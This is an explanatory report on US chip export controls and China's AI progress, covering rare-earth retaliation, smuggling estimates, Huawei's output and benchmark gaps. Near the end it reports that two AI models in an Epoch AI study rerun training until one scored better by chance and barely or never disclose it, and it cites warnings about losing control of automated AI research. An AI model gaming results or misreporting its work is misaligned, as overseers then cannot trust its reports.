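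Beijing also steers buyers away from American chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. In July 2026 the authorities prepared to allow limited purchases of the H200. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while keeping its goal of self-sufficiency. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under case-by-case import licences. The United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

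Beijing's rationing of chip imports is good evidence that it is sincere about self-reliance, because a government that cared only about catching up in AI models would have let in every chip it could get. But Beijing would also ration imports if it only wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

### Rare earths as retaliation

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Chinese mines produce most of the world's output, and Chinese plants do over nine-tenths of the refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of the metals, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot, so manufacturers add small amounts to the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Western companies had let most of the refining go to China because it was polluting and could be done cheaply there. Even the main American mine, at Mountain Pass in California,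 was still sending much of its ore concentrate to China for processing in early 2025.

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began to require a licence for every export of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials were slow to approve applications, and manufacturers held small stocks. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it ran short of magnets, and several European parts suppliers stopped production lines. Washington and Beijing agreed on partial truces in May and June, and shipments of magnets began to recover.

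In September BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed firms. China responded on 9 October with much wider controls. It added five more rare earths and claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese material, as BIS does with American technology. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The usual American threshold for foreign goods is 25 per cent. China also planned to review case by case any rare earths meant for making advanced chips.

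Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, then met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to lower tariffs in exchange for Xi's agreement to resume soybean purchases, act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl and pause the new rare-earth controls. The United States also suspended its rule on subsidiaries. China's pause on the rare-earth controls was due to end in November 2026, but its Commerce Ministry extended it by two months, according to the Reuters story *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (AsiaOne, 2026). The restrictions that China aimed at the United States after the American chip rule of December 2024 have a separate deadline, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

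| Chinese measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences since April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Controls of October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology, battery and graphite materials, and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban aimed at the United States | Gallium, germanium and antimony | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

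The truce has not restored normal trade. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level in late November, according to another Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted there, said Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold if Washington gets tougher. Analysts expect Trump and Xi to discuss an extension in Miami in December.

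Beijing's legal defence of its export controls is hard to reconcile with its complaints about American ones. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Export Controls* (2021) calls such controls a standard international practice. A Commerce Ministry spokeswoman said the same of controls on dual-use goods in May 2025, and the ministry maintains that a control is not a ban, according to CCPIT, a state trade-promotion body. By that reasoning, Washington may control chip exports. The ministry has also admitted to retaliating. In June 2026 it barred dual-use exports to ten American firms, including makers of military drones, according to Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. sanctions on tech giants*. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) cited national security, its non-proliferation duties and Washington's "egregious practice" of listing Chinese firms as military companies.

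The rare-earth controls gave Beijing real power over Washington, but they also showed China's customers the danger of depending on a foreign supplier, as the ZTE ban had shown Beijing. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in the owner of the Mountain Pass mine and guaranteed it a minimum price for its output. New refineries take years to build, so China will probably still dominate the market after several more truces.

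### Two readings of military–civil fusion

Military–civil fusion is China's policy of getting its armed forces and civilian economy to share technology, people and facilities. The idea is decades old, but Xi made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s. The five-year plan uses other words for it but still calls for major infrastructure that meets defence needs and better channels for the army to adopt advanced civilian technology.

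Anyone who shares Spalding's view would take the policy as confirmation that commerce is one front in a war. The Shenzhen company Kuang-Chi seems to fit his theory exactly. Liu Ruopeng founded it in 2010 on research into metamaterials, which can help hide objects from radar. The Jamestown Foundation's *Military-Civil Fusion* describes this research as diverted from a laboratory at Duke University. Chinese media often call Kuang-Chi a fusion enterprise. Liu has denied wrongdoing, and American prosecutors never charged him.

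Beijing describes military-civil fusion as ordinary policy. In 2020 Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying told reporters that the United States had practised fusion since before the First World War and that Lockheed Martin was a product of it, according to the state-run China Daily. She accused Washington of a double standard. Her comparison is partly right, and The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* finds both parallels and differences between the two countries' approaches. In *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, 2021), Yang notes that Chinese reports emphasise the benefits to the defence industry and the army, so Beijing hardly hides the policy's military purpose.

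American officials have sometimes overstated China's policy of military-civil fusion. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in 2020 that Chinese law obliges companies and researchers to share technology with the army. No single law requires that of every company, and China drafted a fusion law but never passed it. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai of the Center for a New American Security argued in 2021 that the strategy was largely an aspiration, which Beijing adopted because its arms makers and private firms worked together badly. Still, a private company in China has much less freedom to refuse to help the army than an American one. Google let its contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage lapse after employees protested in 2018, and a similar public protest is hard to imagine at Huawei.

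An exporter can't tell which reading is right and doesn't need to. If the army can obtain what a civilian laboratory makes, a chip sold to that laboratory may strengthen the army, whatever Beijing's motives. Hua's comparison answers the charge that China is uniquely sinister, but it doesn't reduce that risk.

### Doubts inside and outside China

Some of the sharpest criticism of China's industrial policy has come from its own officials. Lou Jiwei, a former finance minister, said in March 2019 that Made in China 2025 had been a waste of taxpayers' money because the state could not predict which industries would succeed. He lost his post as head of the national pension fund a month later, though he was also past the usual retirement age. In 2022 investigators detained the Big Fund's chief, Ding Wenwu, in a corruption inquiry that reached several of its managers. In July 2025 Xi asked whether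 every province needed to invest in AI, computing centres and electric cars.

Foreign governments complain that state support produces more goods than China can use and that the surplus ruins their manufacturers. The 2025 white paper calls this charge unreasonable and factually wrong. It argues that supply and demand rarely balance anywhere, that countries at every stage of development pay subsidies, and that trade exists so that countries can specialise. But the government's five-year plan, written less than a year later, describes the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand as "acute". Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, judges the plan sturdy in some respects and "frail, even non-existent, in others".

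Chinese scholars have also questioned whether the country can withstand a technological separation. In January 2022 a Peking University institute led by Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known experts on the United States, concluded that both countries would lose from decoupling and that China would probably lose more. The report disappeared from the institute's website within about a week. Officials never published a rebuttal, and Chinese researchers who share the report's doubts now have good reason not to publish them.

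## Have chip controls held China back or made it self-reliant?

Anthropic and Nvidia have made opposite predictions about the chip controls. If a lack of computing power holds Chinese laboratories back, their models should fall further behind as Washington tightens the rules. If losing access to foreign chips pushes China to make its own, Huawei's output should rise until the rules no longer constrain China. Four years after BIS issued its first chip rule, neither has clearly happened. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, and Huawei still produces less than a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia.

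### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that, by this measure, American companies have built every leading model since 2023 and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Those data end in early 2026. Epoch AI later estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026 for models with published weights, the best of which are mostly Chinese.

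CAISI borrows its method from exam marking. Its statisticians treat each model as a student and each task as a question, and assume that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

They then estimate the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or sets of test tasks. On their published scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times the odds on any given task. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

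Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trails American models depend heavily on who picks the tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. On tests that CAISI had committed to in advance, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored within three points of each other on three school mathematics contests whose questions are public. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another computer language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A laboratory can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private one is better evidence.

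CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched overall an American model six months older, and at hacking one four months older. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 then upset these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it had beaten the top American models in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a web page. David Sacks called the result "concerning", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), and used it to argue for lighter regulation at home. A week later, the British and American testers UK AISI and CAISI set K3 a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.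 K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models took full control of the target with about 20 of them, and K3 did so with none. K3 led in front-end coding but was well behind in hacking, a difference that an average across skills would hide.

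Some measures of the gap can't be converted into months. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. A small gap in scores may still take many months to close, as the mathematics contests and PortBench show. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using one fixed set of tests to compare models from different years, because every benchmark is "a product of a particular era".

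Most of these measures leave out models that American laboratories have built but not released, so China's lag behind those laboratories is probably longer. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies has an advantage.

### DeepSeek as the first test

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, the following month. V3's final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek priced the run at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure excludes failed experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, but the run was still small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1, the OpenAI model it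 resembled, took ten times as many.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from February 2025, reports that opponents of the controls argued that efficient models had disproved a core assumption of the policy, that a laboratory needs large amounts of the newest hardware to compete at the frontier. Some thought the controls had even helped China by forcing its engineers to economise. Kyle Chan, a scholar of Chinese industrial policy, gave this some support when he told a House committee in 2026 that Chinese laboratories put efficiency at the centre of their research "largely out of necessity". Moonshot, for example, built its K2 Thinking model to run on 4-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones.

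Supporters of the controls, including Amodei, replied at the time that American laboratories would adopt the same tricks and apply them to more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, but argued that this would matter less than it seemed because the United States would still own far more chips. Chinese models still trailed in December 2025, when DeepSeek's V3.2 scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.

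DeepSeek was a poor test of the controls because it trained on the H800, a chip that the 2022 rule allowed. Its engineers worked around the chip's slower links by setting aside 20 of its 132 processing units to manage the traffic, and they already had their supply when BIS banned the H800 in 2023. R1 is therefore evidence that BIS wrote its first rule badly, but weak evidence of what a Chinese laboratory could do without the H800. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

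Later events give both sides a little support. DeepSeek itself fell further behind. R1 came four months after OpenAI first showed a reasoning model, while V4 Pro matched a model that was eight months old. But Chinese laboratories' models became more useful overall. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

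### Why a tenfold gap in compute looks like seven months

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. At Amodei's guessed rate of progress, fourfold a year, a lag of seven months is worth a factor of

4^(7/12) ≈ 2.2

in compute, so something must be making up the remaining factor of about 4.5.

Epoch AI considers three ways Chinese laboratories might keep up with less compute. Their engineers might invent better methods faster, but invention takes compute too, since laboratories spend more of it on experiments than on final training runs. The richer laboratories also pay junior researchers about twice as much. Chinese laboratories might instead copy published or leaked ideas. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, and several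 laboratories followed o1 with reasoning models of their own. But rivals can copy Chinese ideas too, and a laboratory that learns a trick still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI considers the third explanation, distillation, the strongest, and guesses that it makes a tenfold gap "several times" smaller without closing it.

Waste on the American side is another part of the answer. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's K2 Thinking used 4.2 × 10^24 operations and that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used 5 × 10^26, more than a hundred times as many. Grok 4 scored only two points higher on the index. The Grok figure is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the model was unusually inefficient, but the comparison suggests that extra compute helps less when it is used carelessly.

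If China's lag in AI has stayed steady because the compute gap has, a wider compute gap should lengthen the lag. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said the distance between American and Chinese AI may be widening. He is a competitor who wants more chips, so he is not neutral, but Chinese executives don't often volunteer this opinion.

### Smuggled, rented and missing chips

Nobody declares smuggled chips, so analysts work from indictments, press reports and online advertisements. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) looked at sellers on Chinese marketplaces. Among listings that gave a stock figure, those for complete servers averaged about 1,200 processors and those for separate cards about 400. This implied that around 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand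 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to 2025 using two estimates. The first starts with every alleged smuggling case, a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Researchers discounted this for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to 530,000 on the guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The second estimate, 700,000, multiplies the number of dealers on the Chinese side by the volume each might sell. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

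Huawei got around the controls in a different way, stockpiling over 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, according to figures from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported by The Decoder. A die is the bare piece of silicon before packaging. Huawei's 910C joins two of them, so the stock would make about 1.45 million chips. If each chip equals a third of an H100, the low end of Dwarkesh Patel's estimate, that is nearly half a million H100-equivalents. BIS didn't make foundries check their customers more carefully until January 2025, when Huawei already had the dies.

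Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its count of smuggled chips because renting was generally legal. A single rental contract, Tencent's for 15,000 B200s in Japan, came to about 34,000 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of the median smuggling estimate.

The Megaspeed case shows why Washington learns about leaks late. The Singapore company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the diversion of the missing 50,000 to China as an allegation, since the chips may have gone elsewhere. Nvidia was in the best position to notice the shortfall, but it was also the seller. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. When BIS finally listed Megaspeed, it added six other Southeast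 Asian firms. Listing a company blocks its future orders but does not recover the chips it already has. Prosecutors were also slow in the Supermicro case, where BIS had held up shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Because each is much weaker than Nvidia's current chips, the 2026 total equals about 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, and no more than 6 per cent at the upper end of Epoch AI's range. The growth in the number of chips suggests rapid progress towards self-reliance, though the source of their memory makes that progress look smaller.

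| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from China's CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung memory from a stockpile, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and XMC, another Chinese firm |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the year's chips therefore need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026. If Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that share to only 11 per cent in 2028.

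Other analysts give similar figures. The Council on Foreign Relations got the same 4 and 2 per cent for 2026 and 2027 that Anthropic cites, even after assuming that Huawei would raise its output to four million chips. Feith cites an estimate equivalent to 1 to 2 per cent for 2026. The percentages fall because Nvidia is growing faster, so Huawei can double its production and still fall further behind.

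Manufacturing the processors themselves is less of a problem than it was. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of the year and 80,000 by 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them for millions of Ascend dies a month. Many of those dies fail, however. Flaws fall more or less at random across a wafer, so the share of good dies shrinks with their size:

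share of good dies = e^(−flaws per cm² × area in cm²)

Assume, for illustration, that wafers have 0.2 flaws per square centimetre. About 26 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies, the size in the 910C, would then be free of flaws, compared with 45 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies, the size in the 950. This is probably why Huawei shrank its dies when it moved production from TSMC to SMIC, although a smaller die can do less computation. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with roughly three at TSMC for similar chips, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. This slows learning, because engineers have to wait that long to see the results of a change.

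The controls on chipmaking tools have probably done more than any other part of the policy. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre with its best mass-production process, while TSMC will fit 224 million with the process used for Nvidia's Rubin chip. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese firms will produce extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then. Huawei is catching up faster in memory. Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI projects that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028.

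### The chips Beijing turned away

Chinese companies bought American chips eagerly when both governments let them. Epoch AI estimates that they imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025.

The H200 offered far more. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimated that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculated that sales at the limit would give China over 250 per cent more processing power in 2026 than it would otherwise have had. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would have matched Colossus 2, xAI's giant data centre, as it stood in March. The 250 per cent figure probably assumes low Chinese production,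 since a million H200s would only slightly more than double Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's output, though that would still be a large gain.

Beijing mostly declined it, and by June Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) had concluded that American companies were out of the Chinese market. So China's shortage of compute in 2026 is partly Beijing's doing, and attributing all of it to American controls overstates their effect.

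Huang would answer that Beijing learned to refuse American chips because of the controls. That may well be true, but Beijing had already learned the lesson from the ZTE ban in 2018, before there were any chip rules, and Chinese officials wouldn't forget it if free sales resumed. Chinese analysts expect scarcity to speed up the switch to domestic suppliers. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Tao that a long halt in H200 shipments could hasten the move to domestic chips for running models. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, said that Ascends and the processors of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, could already do much of that work. Neither made the same claim about training models.

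### Rhodium's two futures

Rhodium Group compares two scenarios for American policy, supervised renting and strict enforcement. Strict enforcement would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from 6 to 12. Rhodium Group therefore expects smuggling, unregulated renting and H200 sales to supply half of China's compute that year, which is a strong argument that enforcement matters in the short run.

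The outcome by 2030 also depends on how well Chinese factories perform. Inverting the firm's ratios makes the size of each effect easier to see.

| Chinese compute in 2030 per 100 American units | Slow growth in Chinese chip production | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 20 | 33 |
| Strict enforcement | 6 | 20 |

Renting adds 13 or 14 units whether Chinese factories produce quickly or slowly, and faster production adds 13 or 14 units under either American policy. American policy and Chinese production therefore matter about equally in 2030. Rhodium Group is right that production is the dominant variable at the end of its strict scenario, because strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with little else to rely on.

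Rhodium Group treats US restrictions and the growth of China's chipmaking as separate, but Huang argues that they are linked. If he is completely right that denying China access speeds up its factory building and granting access slows it, Washington would be choosing between strict enforcement with fast growth and renting with slow growth. Both give China 20 units of compute in 2030, but strict enforcement gives it fewer in 2027. On these numbers, renting would not hold down Chinese compute better than strict enforcement before 2030. It might after 2030, because a country with good factories keeps building, while rented access can still be cut off.

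He is probably not completely right. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to stay on course for self-reliance whatever Washington does, and the rationing of the H200 supports that. Whether growth is slow or fast depends mainly on whether CXMT can make high-bandwidth memory in volume. Epoch AI's projections for Huawei suggest slow growth until at least 2028.

If Trump keeps wavering between the two courses, as Rhodium Group expects, Chinese firms will still be able to exploit some gaps in the controls while their factories keep growing.

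### What the controls cost American suppliers

The best evidence on costs is a 2024 staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and colleagues. It compares the share prices of American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls with the rest of the market around the announcement. These suppliers lost about 2.5 per cent of their value, or $857 million each on average and $130 billion in all. Banks then lent them less, and their profits and employment fell. Many suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, and the economists found no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

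These are real losses, but they reflect what investors expected within weeks of each announcement, and most of the suppliers in the study have little to do with AI. Nvidia's sales have since grown rapidly despite the loss of the Chinese market. The controls at first brought toolmakers' sales forward, because Chinese factories stocked up on equipment they feared losing access to. Applied Materials got more than two-fifths of its revenue from China in early 2024. The controls will hurt toolmakers later, when the stockpiling ends and their Chinese rivals have had several years of protected customers.

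Biden's officials promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. The Asia Society finds that the yard has grown to include AI, biotechnology and green technology, which brings whole supply chains under the controls. That criticism doesn't apply to advanced chips, the narrowest and best-justified part of the yard, but the losses at ordinary suppliers are a reason to limit the other controls.

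### What would settle the argument

Other causes besides the controls also hold China back and push it toward self-reliance. By Stanford's count, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, so Chinese laboratories would be short of compute even if Nvidia could sell them anything. These figures leave out Chinese state money, so the real gap is smaller. China's push for self-reliance also began before the controls. The Big Fund dates from 2014, and SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet machines in the summer of 2022, months before the first chip rule. The controls on tools have held back SMIC's process and those on chips have made compute more expensive, but China already wanted to do without foreign tools and chips.

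It is harder to say how much of the Chinese models' quality is homegrown. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide it into a part that comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models as tools. American enforcement affects only the second part. Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a hint about how large each part is. Moonshot released it in October, after American laboratories had strengthened their defences against distillation. 佘 takes it as proof that Chinese models don't depend on copying, but Moonshot may have trained it partly on answers collected from American models before the defences were strengthened.

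The rule on remote access offers a better test, because it should cut off a large source of compute at a known date, 17 February 2027. If Washington also stops the smuggling and the H200 sales, Rhodium Group's gap doubles, and at Amodei's rate a doubling is worth

log 2 ÷ log 4 = 0.5 years

so the Chinese lag should grow by about six months, once laboratories have trained a generation of models on what is left. A lag of a year or more on private tests such as PortBench by the middle of 2028 would be good evidence that compute was the limit and the controls work. If the lag is still four to eight months despite real enforcement, Anthropic's argument for denying chips loses most of its force. Tighter defences against distillation will muddy the result, because they should lengthen the lag too.

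A Chinese model within a few months of the frontier, trained entirely on processors with Chinese dies and memory, would be strong evidence of self-reliance. Huawei's rising sales are weaker evidence as long as its chips contain Samsung memory and TSMC silicon.

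## Would a lead in frontier AI be decisive?

How much a lag of four to eight months matters depends on what the leader can do in that time. Rhodium Group calls this the fundamental question behind the dispute over controls. Full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, might give the leading laboratory an advantage nobody can overcome, or its effects might arrive gradually. Anthropic's urgency is based on the assumption that the advantage would be insurmountable, while Huang's case for selling chips depends on something close to gradual effects.

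### How months could become a lasting lead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a simple version of the argument that a lead would be decisive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which sold training data to AI laboratories and had Pentagon contracts. They imagine an AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. A laboratory that ran 10,000 copies would have the equivalent of a million researchers working around the clock. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, the laboratory would complete a decade of development in a year.

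A speed-up like that wouldn't lengthen the follower's lag by itself. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is seven months behind, the average that Epoch AI measured, and follows the same path. It gets its own automated researchers seven months after the American laboratory and then speeds up too, so on the calendar it stays seven months behind. But the leader now achieves far more in those months:

7 months × 10 = 70 months of progress at the old pace

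A gap of nearly six years' progress could be enormous, but it lasts only while progress stays that fast. If the leader runs out of easy improvements and stalls, the follower catches up seven months later.

To keep its lead for good, the leader would have to do more. With much more compute, its automated researchers could run many more experiments, which would lengthen the rival's lag. Or it could use its months of superiority to stop the rival, by breaking into the rival's laboratories or building a weapon the rival can't counter. This is the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and colleagues warn of. They also think a laboratory running automated research at full speed would probably lose control of it.

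### What could slow the process

The parts of research that AI can't do set the pace for the rest. If AI takes over a share of the work and finishes it instantly, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − share)

Automating half of the work doubles the pace, and a tenfold gain requires automating nine-tenths. In *Research acceleration* (2026), its September account of how its staff use AI, OpenAI says it expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck as automation advances.

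Compute is another limit. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure machines, and the chips allocated to such models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers quickly moved other projects onto the freed chips, making up about 85 per cent of the drop. A laboratory with that much work already waiting couldn't run every experiment that a million automated researchers might propose.

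Secrets also leak. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely copied an American design its spies had stolen. Even that monopoly did not stop Stalin from tightening his hold on eastern Europe and blockading Berlin. AI methods should spread faster than bomb designs, because rivals can learn from published papers, former employees and the models' own answers. But rivals couldn't train on the answers of a model that a laboratory kept to itself, and American laboratories already have stronger models than the ones they sell.

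### How much AI research AI does now

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. But models can complete increasingly long tasks. METR measures a task by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that METR's estimates rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. That is more than ten doublings, or one about every four and a half months. METR did not consider its figures for Sol robust, which makes the trend harder to extend.

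OpenAI, which sells AI agents, said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's figures from November:

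| Task | Agents' success without human help |
|---|---|
| Work that takes a person 2 to 4 hours | 46 per cent in October, 23 per cent in March |
| Work that takes a person 4 to 8 hours | 35 per cent in October, 13 per cent in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79 per cent, August to October |
| Writing the code that serves models to users | 25 per cent, August to October |

OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over to the agents. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the agents, but only 30 per cent of its compute. Although the question was hypothetical, the answers suggest that compute is already scarcer than labour.

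Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision. Even if Claude did that share instantly, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast overall if the rest took as long as before. The Rundown AI also describes a November assessment in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Both figures can be right, because AI also speeds up work that people lead. However, METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

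Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. If METR is right that the pace has nearly doubled, a seven-month lead now equals about 13 months of progress at the old rate. That lead is valuable to an army or a hacker, but a follower could still catch up.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI models can come up with new ideas that work, which is harder than completing assigned tasks. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous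 reading, and 15 per cent after they allowed for how much its method slowed training.

Fable 5 and Sol also repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing and Sol did not mention it at all, so a person would have to check everything they produced. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human method, scored higher but still fell short. These results come from one task, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

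*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

Agents do better when a computer can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents look for training methods that would reduce ten faults in a model, such as deception and flattery. They did this work in an Anthropic fellowship programme. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents could try many ideas because each attempt needed only about half an hour of training on one chip. Some important research problems can also be tested with this little compute.

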